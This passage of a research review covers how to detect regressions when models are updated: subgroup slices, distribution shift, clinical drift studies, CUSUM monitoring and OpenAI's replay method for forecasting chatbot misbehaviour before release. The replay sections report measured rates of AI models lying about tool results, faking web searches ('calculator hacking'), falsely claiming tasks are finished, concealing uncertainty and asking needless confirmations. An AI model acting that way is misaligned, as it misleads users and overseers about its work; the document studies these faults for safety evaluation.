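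No published study appears to have run a slice discovery algorithm on negative flips and then tested the resulting slices on later updates. Two tools come close. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares the outputs of an old and a new language model. GPT-4 describes how the two sets of outputs differ, and users can turn a description into an automatic check. In a study, 12 participants found 165 planted errors with the tool and 86 with a spreadsheet. But the component that picks out outputs with a given fault found only 38% of them, so a slice built that way would leave out most of the cases it was meant to cover. Of the outputs it picked, 31% did not have the fault. The tool also looks for any difference in behaviour, not only for right answers that became wrong.

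Muse and colleagues look for regressions in software that uses a language model to fix bugs. Their method divides the test set into slices on which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After an update, it runs a few examples from each slice on the new version, uses the logs to estimate where failure has become more likely, and tests those slices first. This found regressed slices sooner than random order on every dataset and testing budget they tried. However, random order is a weak baseline, and the slices are based on the old version's results, so a group of examples that only the new version handles badly may be scattered across several slices. Muse and colleagues call automatic slicing for regression tests an open research problem.

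## Studies of changing data: which subgroups lose accuracy and how the tests age

Slice discovery and the experiments on model updates both rely on stored examples. On live traffic, a slice can lose accuracy even when the model hasn't changed, and the tests go out of date.

### Two kinds of shift

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a model's average loss between old and new data into two parts:

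E_1[ℓ] − E_0[ℓ] = (E_1[Z_0] − E_0[Z_0]) + E_1[Z_1 − Z_0].

Here ℓ is the loss. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. E_0 and E_1 are averages over the old and new data. Z_0(x) is the model's expected loss on input x under the old right answers, and Z_1(x) is its expected loss under the new ones. The part in brackets is the effect of covariate shift, the change in loss when the inputs change but the old answers still apply. The last part is the effect of outcome shift, which is the further change in loss from switching to the new answers on the new inputs.

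Estimating Z_0 for a kind of input requires examples of it in the old data, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures outcome shift only on a shared distribution, made up of inputs that occur in both datasets.

Under covariate shift, the slices' recorded shares of traffic go out of date. In the worked example, the slice made up 3% of traffic, and the candidate got 80% right there and 91% elsewhere. Suppose a team without slice tests released it and the slice then grew to 12% of traffic. The aggregate score would fall from 90.7% to 0.12 × 80 + 0.88 × 91 = 89.7%, although no slice got worse. The slice scores are still correct, but the tolerances may need review, because a two-point loss on the slice used to lower average accuracy by 0.06 points and now lowers it by 0.24.

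Outcome shift does more damage to a suite because it makes the stored labels wrong. Suppose a new refund policy changes the right answer for 60 of the 300 examples in the slice. The current model gives the old answer to all 60 and is right on 210 of the other 240. Its true accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, but it still scores 90% on the stored labels. An otherwise identical candidate that has learned the new policy has a true accuracy of 90% but scores 70% on those labels, so the slice test would block the better model.

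### Reweighting slices by current traffic

When only the shares have changed, a team can repair the aggregate score without labelling anything. It applies each slice's rule to recent traffic, counts the matches and computes

estimated accuracy = Σ_s (current share of slice s) × (accuracy on stored examples of slice s),

where the slices do not overlap and together cover all traffic. In the example, each stored example from the slice gets a weight of 12/3 = 4, and every other example gets 88/97, or 0.91. The traffic has to be recent, so old public chats would not do.

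Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, extended this to slices that overlap or whose rules make mistakes. They compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy on the new data:

| What changed | Error of the unweighted score, in points | Error after reweighting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Blurry photographs of faces, from 1% to 30% | 1.74 | 0.16 |
| Shares of online comments that mention eight identity groups | 1.62 | 0.12 |
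| Sentence pairs from one genre, then from many (average of eight models) | 6.2 | 3.6 |

The photographs match the worked example most closely. The model was 97.5% accurate on sharp images and about 91% on blurry ones, and a single slice captured the whole change. For the comments, keyword rules such as a search for "man" or "men" worked about as well as hand-made labels. The sentence pairs changed in many ways at once, and Chen and colleagues had no list of those changes, so they built slices from the model's predictions and uncertainty. These slices removed less than half of the error.

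Reweighting can't correct for outcome shift, because changing an example's weight doesn't fix a wrong label. It also can't help with a new kind of request that has no stored examples.

The method also fails when the slices are too broad. In their hardest test, Chen and colleagues used sentence pairs in which the second sentence only reuses words from the first, and the model had to decide whether the second followed from the first. It didn't follow in only 1.7% of these pairs in the original data, compared with half of them in the new data. With one slice for all such pairs, the estimate was off by 16.9 points because the mix inside the slice had changed. Adding more slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding another, based on a classifier trained to tell old data from new, reduced it to 0.6. Even that result depended on moving 1% of the new pairs into the old data, which gave the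 method some suitable examples to weight.

Large weights also make the estimate less precise. In the worked example, the standard error of the candidate's aggregate score rises from 0.29 to 0.38 points, and more than half of the variance comes from the 300 examples in the slice. A team that expects a slice to grow can reduce this error by labeling more examples from it early.

### Separating a worse model from harder data

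A rolling set, which the team regularly refills with recent labelled examples, avoids old labels and old shares. But its scores are not comparable from one release to the next, because both the model and the examples have changed. Scoring both models on both a frozen and a rolling set solves this. For one slice, the results might be:

| | Frozen set | Rolling set | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
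| Current model | 90% | 84% | −6 |
| Candidate model | 89% | 83% | −6 |
| Effect of the update | −1 | −1 | |

A team that compared last year's 90% with today's 83% would attribute the whole seven-point drop to the candidate. The update accounts for only one of those points, and keeping the current model would not recover the other six.

The two effects can also interact. If the candidate scored 89% on the frozen set and 77% on the rolling set, it would be one point worse than the current model on old requests and seven points worse on new ones. Testing only on the frozen set would miss most of that regression. The rolling column matters more for the release decision because it is closer to what users send now. The frozen column shows the trend over several releases, though it becomes less reliable as the set is reused.

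Interactions are hard to measure on small slices. With 300 examples in each set and 10% of answers flipping, the standard error is 1.8 points for the update's effect in each column and 2.6 points for the difference between the columns. For the current model, the effect of the data has a standard error of 2.7 points, because the two sets contain different examples and the team can't pair them. The six-point drop is therefore only just significant.

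Scores on the rolling set can fall because the inputs are harder or because the correct answers have changed. The team can find out which by relabeling the frozen inputs under today's rules. In the refund example, the current model's score on the same 300 inputs would drop from 90% to 70%. Because the inputs are identical, the drop must come from a change in the correct answers or in how people label them.

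Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used four datasets on 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each dataset into six batches by date. They left one model unchanged and retrained others on the last batch, on a random sample of past data or on all past data. They then scored each model on the next batch and on a fixed group of held-out patients.

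Retraining on all past data raised the average AUC from about 0.61 to 0.65. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) When the researchers split patients into two groups by their caregivers' education, they found that retraining raised the average AUC from 0.59 to 0.64 but also widened the gap between the groups from 0.07 to 0.10.

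Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the last batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their results do not fully support this. The gap between the sexes in the share of high-risk weeks detected was 0.13 after last-batch retraining, smaller than with any other strategy, and 0.21 with no retraining. The datasets are also very small for this purpose, with 99 to 181 people each, so a batch held about 17 to 30 people and the fixed group about 10 to 18. The design is worth copying with much more data.

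### SHIFT: testing for a subgroup that has lost accuracy

The two-by-two comparison works for slices that a team already has. Singh and colleagues developed SHIFT, which tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost accuracy, including one that nobody has named. It compares one model's accuracy on old and new data, which is one row of the table.

A domain expert first chooses a minimum subgroup size ε, given as a share of the data, and a tolerance τ. A subgroup must exceed ε in both datasets, so with ε = 5% the method would ignore the original 3% slice. These limits prevent alarms about tiny groups or negligible drops.

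In the first stage, SHIFT runs two tests. Each starts from the assumption that every large enough subgroup A is within tolerance:

- covariate shift: E_1[Z_0 | A] − E_0[Z_0 | A] ≤ τ;
- outcome shift: E_1[Z_1 − Z_0 | A] ≤ τ.

If SHIFT rejects either assumption, at least one subgroup has lost more accuracy than the tolerance allows, and the test that failed identifies the kind of shift.

The number of possible subgroups is practically unlimited, so SHIFT splits the data, as JANUS does. On the first part, it trains models to predict the loss for each input under the old and the new answers. For outcome shift, the suspected subgroup is every input where the predicted loss has risen by more than τ. The search for covariate shift is more complicated because it must account for how common each input has become. On the second part, SHIFT tests only the suspected subgroup and corrects for errors in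 the trained models. A poor search can make SHIFT miss a real drop but does not raise the false-alarm rate.

The second stage looks for a cause. For each variable or group of variables, SHIFT tests whether a change in those variables alone would reproduce the loss in every large subgroup to within τ. It discards explanations that fail this test and keeps the rest for a person to check. In a small dataset, passing the test is weak evidence for an explanation.

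Singh and colleagues simulated datasets with 8,000 examples each of old and new data, changing either the outcomes (an outcome shift) or the inputs (a covariate shift) in one subgroup. With τ = 0 and ε = 5%, SHIFT detected the outcome shift in 56% of the datasets and the covariate shift in 94%, compared with 26% and 46% for the better of two standard tests. SHIFT identified the subgroup's members with an accuracy of 73.7% for the outcome shift but only 41.9% for the covariate shift. An alarm is therefore better evidence that some subgroup has lost accuracy than of which examples belong to it, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that every subgroup has kept its accuracy.

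### Health insurance and hospital readmission

Singh and colleagues also tried SHIFT on two models that were trained in one place and applied in another. The first was a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person has public health insurance. They trained it on data from Nebraska and applied it in Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7% lower on average. SHIFT found both kinds of shift. The subgroup identified by the outcome test contained 50.6% of the Louisiana data, and accuracy there fell by 19.4%. If that group was about as common in Nebraska, accuracy for the other half fell by around 8%. A test of average accuracy would have caught the overall decline but not the difference between the two halves.

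The second model, from an academic hospital, predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. In a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the patients there, accuracy fell by 15.4%. If the subgroup was equally common at both hospitals, it accounts for the entire average drop, since 41.8% of 15.4% is 6.4%.

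The number of emergency department visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of shift. When one variable explains both, its definition may have changed. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted the visits from their records differently. After they corrected this, the drop from covariate shift was no longer significant. Retraining the model instead of correcting the data would have built the inconsistency into the new model.

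These are useful demonstrations of diagnosis, but they compare places rather than dates, so they can't show how quickly a model or a test suite ages at one hospital.

### Retraining that harms other groups

For the insurance model, Singh and colleagues compared retraining for everyone with an update limited to the affected subgroup and its demographic variables. The general retraining raised overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, and the targeted update raised it to 0.748. But one subgroup had an AUC of 0.418 after the general retraining, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.664 after the targeted update.

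Singh and colleagues conclude that general retraining harmed some subgroups, and the pattern fits their other results. The size of the harm is much less certain, because the 95% intervals for the retrained model (0.246 to 0.592) and the targeted update (0.468 to 0.836) overlap. The comparison also favours the targeted update, because it uses subgroups chosen because they did badly under the other models. A fair test would also search for subgroups that the targeted update harmed.

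Retraining doesn't necessarily help the groups that lost the most accuracy, either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined how a model that predicts prolonged opioid use performed when applied at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. Patients with depression or earlier exposure to opioids lost more accuracy than patients in general, and differences between groups remained after retraining.

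In *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024) argue that the repair for a model whose performance has declined should depend on the cause. They give the example of a faulty sensor that makes 80% of the labels in one batch meaningless. Retraining on that batch is worse than doing nothing. A rolling test set drawn from the same batch would hide the damage, because a model that had learned the corrupted labels could score well on them. A team should therefore check a sample of the new labels by hand before it retrains or refreshes its tests.

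### Finding the worst subgroup with few labels

SHIFT needs thousands of labelled examples from both periods. When labels are expensive, a team can choose which subgroups to label as it goes. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) does this with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a function's lowest or highest value with few measurements.

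The method first labels examples from a few subgroups and measures the model's performance on each. It then fits a statistical model that predicts performance on every other subgroup and the uncertainty of each prediction. Next it labels examples from the subgroup with the largest expected drop below the lowest score so far, which favours subgroups whose predicted score is low or very uncertain. It updates the predictions after each measurement and stops when the labelling budget runs out.

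On census data with subgroups defined by age, race, gender and relationship, Ha found the worst subgroup after measuring about 100. On bicycle rental data, where hour, season and working day give 192 combinations even before weather is added, it took 50 to 70 measurements. Random and exhaustive search both took much longer.

The savings are smaller than they look, because each measurement needs enough labels to score a whole subgroup. At 50 labels each, 100 measurements take 5,000 labels. The team would then have to confirm the lowest score on new examples. The data were also static, whereas on live traffic the worst subgroup could change during the search. A team looking for regressions could search for the largest drop in score from the current model to the candidate instead of the lowest score.

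*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes testing for changes in the relation between a model's inputs and whether its predictions are correct. Such a test can detect a decline in performance in a local subgroup at or above a set minimum size, even when the overall score is stable. To reduce the number of labels needed, the paper suggests choosing the most informative examples to label. It lists gradual decline as an open problem.

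Some monitors need no labels. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes one for a model that detects bleeding in the brain on scans. The monitor measures how often five independent models agree with the main one. Disagreement can help a team decide which scans to label first. But agreement doesn't show that the models are correct, so if all six make the same errors on images from a new scanner, the monitor won't detect the problem.

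### Watching a slice over time

A team that tests a slice on new examples every week at the 5% significance level should expect a false alarm every 20 weeks on average, even if nothing changes. A stricter level reduces false alarms but takes longer to detect small declines, because each test uses only that week's examples.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence across weeks:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − e_0 − k).

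Here e_t is the slice's error rate in week t, e_0 is its normal error rate, and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. When S_t rises above a limit h, the team gets an alarm. Good weeks reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long good period can't hide a later decline.

Suppose a team labels 100 requests from a slice every week and the normal error rate is 10%. The weekly rate then has a standard deviation of three percentage points. By standard results for normally distributed data, CUSUM with k = 1.5 points and h = 12 points gives a false alarm about once in 336 weeks. If the error rate rises to 13% and stays there, CUSUM raises an alarm after about eight weeks on average. Separate weekly tests with the same false-alarm rate would take about 25 weeks. With 50 independent slices, though, the team would get a false alarm from CUSUM about every seven weeks. Late labels add to the detection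 time.

*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to clinical models. It tracks differences between groups in the share of true cases that the model detects, and reports the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a change. The paper describes this as an initial probe, well short of a validated monitoring tool.

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but over a long enough period one is certain. A team that wants to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm can allow an error probability of δ/(t(t+1)) in week t, since these amounts add up to δ however long monitoring continues. With Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 0.05 and 100 labels a week, the margin of error after a year is 3.2 points, nearly twice the 1.7 points for a single test planned in advance. Averaging over the whole year also dilutes a decline that begins late in the year.

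Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that raises an alarm only for shifts that harm average performance. Running the method on each slice separately, with δ divided by the number of slices, would extend it to a suite.

### Ten years of surgical patients

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of how subgroup accuracy changes. The researchers trained models on operations at VA hospitals in 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then measured performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The full dataset contained 1.74 million operations. They evaluated both the original models and copies recalibrated whenever the predicted risks drifted too far from the observed rates. The models were not in clinical use, so the results show what would have happened to a deployed model.

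Accuracy declined in all three original models, and the gap in accuracy between women and men widened in each. Recalibration brought that gap close to its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the model for deaths and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients. Recalibration improved its accuracy for both groups, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

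The gap between two groups can narrow because a model got worse for one of them. For pneumonia, the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the gap between the sexes shrank. A monitor that tracked only the gap, as *KAISEN* does for detection rates, would have shown an improvement, while a slice test for men would have detected the decline. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, a review, recommends setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group rather than putting equality above all else.

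Whether a slice seems to age also depends on the metric. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies cases where an outcome becomes more or less common within a group while the people who have it look the same as before. It proves that some fairness measures then stay fixed for an unchanged model and others drift. In the surgical data for 2013, the readmission model detected 69.4% of readmissions and correctly cleared 67.8% of other patients, and about 18% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% over the decade. If both of the model's rates had stayed the same, that fall alone would have reduced the 18% to 14.5%. A slice test on this measure would fail, although the model would distinguish patients who are readmitted from those who are not as well as before.

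Even this dataset had little data for some slices. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, but that was still only about 3,700 operations a quarter, with at most 37 deaths at a death rate of 1% or less. The share of these deaths that the model detected therefore had a standard error of at least six percentage points in a typical quarter. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and did not correct for their many comparisons, though they used a stricter significance level of 1%.

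### A breast-screening model on newer scanners

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model on 115,973 stored mammograms from 2015 and 2016. In 2023 they ran it live on 9,266 women at 12 British screening sites, without letting it affect the women's care.

The researchers had set the model's decision threshold on the older data. In the first weeks at the two screening services, the model recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After a change to the threshold, the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUC was 0.98 both in the older data and in live use, so it still ranked women by risk as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the data. A slice test should score the final decision at the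 threshold in use, because this kind of failure doesn't change the AUC.

One slice of the older data had shown a similar problem. The model recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer scanner accounted for only 4,692 images, so it had little effect on the average. If newer scanners had become more common by 2023, that could explain part of the change, though the human readers' results had shifted too.

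The team noticed the problem within two weeks because a recall rate requires no diagnosis. Accuracy takes far longer to measure. In the older data, the model detected 91.3% of the cancers found by screening, but only 54.1% of all cancers that appeared within 39 months. A rolling set with recent labels would contain mostly cancers found by screening and make the model look much better than it is. The live study had only 73 cancers, too few to track accuracy by age or ethnicity, and Kelly and colleagues note that large swings from week to week make drift hard to detect.

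### When the model changes its own labels

*Equity Signals from a Deployed Early Warning Model*, a summary of a 2025 study by Colacci and colleagues, describes CHARTwatch, a system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to die or need intensive care. These warnings can affect care and so change the outcomes used to judge the system. CHARTwatch detected similar shares of the patients who died or needed intensive care in every group studied, but it gave more false alarms for the oldest patients. The study had too few deaths and transfers to intensive care to examine combined groups, such as older homeless patients.

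After the hospital introduced the system, staff recorded vital signs more often and prescribed more antibiotics. Deaths among patients who were not in palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, though a before-and-after comparison can't show that the warnings caused this. If a warning saves a patient, it appears in the data as a false alarm. The model therefore appears less accurate for groups that benefit more from it, and a slice test on recent outcomes could fail because the warnings work. The researchers also calculated which patients the system would have flagged before it was introduced, when no warning could affect care. Outcomes from that period don't have this problem, but they go out of date.

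## Replay studies: running production traffic through a new model before release

To replay traffic, a team takes inputs that users recently sent to the current model, runs them through the candidate model and grades the answers before release. In a shadow run, the candidate answers live requests alongside the current system, but nobody acts on its answers, as in Kelly and colleagues' live test of the breast-screening model. Both methods test the candidate on the mix of requests that a product receives, which a stored benchmark can't do.

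### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described OpenAI's replay method and tested it on ChatGPT. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next reply, in an environment as close to the live product as possible.
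3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grader for each kind (a language model with a set prompt), and count how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic from the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

The fifth step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast of 15.9 violations per 100,000 replies can turn out to be wrong. A score of 83% on a set of hard prompts doesn't predict what users will see.

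The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so the earlier replies come from the old model and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. About 700,000 conversations came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned conduct, such as lying about the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

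They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which cover nine of the content categories and are real requests chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would not change from the previous model.

### Predicting the direction of change

Both the replay and the hard prompts could predict 27 changes, one for each of nine content categories in each of three updates. The replay got the direction right for 20 of them and the hard prompts for 16. Among the 13 changes in which the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was right on 12 and the hard prompts on seven.

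The replay's lead over the hard prompts is less secure than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change and the researchers counted that as wrong. The replay's evidence on extremism was thin. For GPT-5.4, it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000 replies, a difference of one reply in 200,000. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. Even with extremism included, the replay was right and the hard prompts wrong in only five cases, and the reverse never happened. An exact two-sided test of that result gives a p-value of 0.0625.

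The ties on extremism expose a weakness of fixed hard prompts. Once every model passes all of them, they can no longer show an improvement, and they show a decline only if it affects those particular prompts.

### Predicting the rate

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts ranged from almost exact to badly wrong. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
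|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low. The forecast was well below GPT-5.2's rate, but the true rate tripled. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

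Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three new models), forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 15 or 6.7.

Across the 20 published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which need no simulation. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare.

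In the main planned test, the forecasts did not beat the assumption that nothing changes. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases they later counted. The replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This scoring gives common faults a lot of weight, and the average would have favoured the replay if fabricated facts had been left out. The researchers had also mistyped the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Before they corrected the error, the replay appeared to be ahead, though not significantly.

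The replay was closer than the old rate to the rate after release for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less. But a team can't know beforehand which rates will change that much. The comparison in the first group also favours the replay, because the group includes only cases where the old rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

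The replay's average score did beat the hard prompts' (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because the result includes corrections they made after seeing the outcomes. It also comes from their second set of forecasts, which they registered after the model's release. The team registered the first set on 6 March, and those forecasts did not significantly beat either of the simpler methods. After GPT-5.4 came out, the team improved the simulation and registered the second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

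### An unfaithful environment or changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the test environment differs from the live product, or because users send the new model different requests. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast / actual = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / actual).

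The forecast is the replay on old traffic. The first factor holds the model and the environment fixed, so any difference comes from the traffic (a covariate shift). The second holds the model and the traffic fixed, so any difference comes from the environment, apart from sampling noise.

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. Errors from the environment and from other sources can also cancel each other out, so one accurate forecast doesn't show that the environment matches the live product.

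Before any release, a team can partly test the replay environment by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the resulting rates with those already measured in production. If the rates differ, the environment needs work before the team can trust a forecast for the candidate model.

Misbehaviour rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the typical kind, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than it changed between adjacent deployments, although the largest changes came between deployments. Some of the weekly variation may come from edits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. Whatever its cause, this variation is another reason to score both models on the same traffic. The researchers had drawn conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent traffic might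 have given better forecasts.

### Replaying both models

By July, OpenAI was using the method in routine releases with a better design. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes replaying GPT-5.5 traffic through both GPT-5.5 and the largest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then compared the two models' simulated fault rates. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some fault for both models, the ratio between the rates is still right. Slice tests rely on the same reasoning, since both models answer the same examples.

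GPT-5.5's simulated and real rates differed by a median of 1.2 times for harmful content and 1.5 times for misaligned conduct. To judge how much of this was chance, OpenAI used the number of cases behind each rate. If the production sample contains k₁ cases and the simulation k₂, the logarithm of the ratio between the rates has a standard error of roughly

√(1/k₁ + 1/k₂).

If each sample contains ten cases, the two measured rates will differ by a factor of more than 2.1 about one time in ten, even when the true rates are identical. With 100 cases in each sample, that factor falls to 1.26. Most of the differences for harmful content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned conduct were not.

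From the comparison, OpenAI predicted four statistically significant changes. Sexual content that breaks its rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. Bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%, false claims to have finished a task by about 30%, and concealed uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI tested at the 10% level without correcting for multiple tests, so if it tested about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, as in the June study, chance alone would produce about two significant results.

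The hard prompts gave different results for the same update. The share of safe replies hardly changed for sexual content (94.4% to 94.8%) but fell from 80.0% to 70.8% for gore, where the replay showed no significant change. These results can both be correct because the replay includes each kind of request as often as users make it, while the hard prompts include only difficult requests. A team that used only one of the two tests would have missed a possible regression.

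The fifth step was hard to keep up. OpenAI had also estimated rates for GPT-5.5 before its release, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with the actual rates. A team that improves its replay software should keep the old version running until it has checked that version's last set of forecasts.

### The cost of old public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would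 misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much is lost by using test data that are two to three years old and come from a different group of users. They don't separate the effect of age from the effect of the different users, so a team can't use them to predict how fast its own frozen set will go out of date.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks. About 67% of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so there was little for an agent to do. They reported errors about 37 times as large for those six kinds as for the rest. That figure is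 hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all misaligned conduct, but the six were also significantly harder to predict on a separate statistical score.

Old conversations can still reveal new faults. When replayed on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use, even though that fault was unknown when people wrote the messages. A team with limited time can therefore prioritize refreshing the slices where users' habits have changed most, such as tool use, and keep simple questions for longer.

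### Rare groups in a uniform sample

The 20 kinds of misbehaviour classify the model's replies, not the users' requests, so they are not slices. Williams and colleagues report rates by fault and by deployment, down to weekly figures, but never by language, country or type of customer. Their results therefore can't show whether a replay would catch a regression that affects one group of users.

An overall rate can hide a regression in a single slice. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and an update makes it ten times as common in a slice with 3% of traffic. The overall rate rises only to 12.7 per 100,000, a factor of 1.27, which is smaller than the method's median error.

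A team can sort the replayed conversations into slices, but a uniform sample gives small slices few examples. Of 200,000 conversations, about 6,000 would belong to the 3% slice. That is plenty for testing ordinary mistakes at a two-point tolerance, but a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would appear in the slice less than once on average. By the planning formula from the theory section, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 185,000 examples from the slice, which would require a uniform sample of about 6.2 million conversations.

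New faults are also harder to find within a slice. The researchers calculated that an audit of 700,000 conversations should find any new kind of misbehaviour that affects at least about 0.003% of replies, if the audit always notices a fault with ten or more cases. A fault that occurs only in the 3% slice has to affect about 0.1% of replies there to be found. The evidence for this sensitivity is limited to one fault, calculator hacking, which was the only new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic that the researchers knew of in these deployments. They established afterwards that the audit would have found it.

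Stratified sampling provides enough examples from small slices. The team draws a fixed number of conversations from each slice and weights the results by the slices' shares of traffic, as it does when reweighting stored examples. With 100,000 conversations from the 3% slice and 100,000 from the rest, the slice has almost 17 times as many examples as in a uniform sample of 200,000, and its standard error falls to about a quarter. But the standard error of the overall rate rises by about 37% if the fault is equally common in both parts. To find 100,000 members of the slice, the team has to apply the slice's rule to about 3.3 million conversations, but applying the rule requires no grading.

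Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling for a slightly different purpose, to find very rare and serious failures by drawing more of the conversations likely to cause them. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. This use requires a good guess about which conversations are dangerous, while sampling for a slice requires only the slice's rule. OpenAI puts the method's current limit at about one case in 200,000 messages and says that red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is still needed for anything rarer.

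A replay study cannot test traffic that is missing from the pool it samples. The June study excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using OpenAI's API, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, temporary chats, and all conversations with file attachments. Slices for business customers or questions about uploaded documents would therefore be empty. The GPT-5.6 replay of ChatGPT excluded conversations with images or other media. A team with such gaps needs another source of examples, such as a shadow run at a customer that agrees to one.

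### Simulated tools for agents

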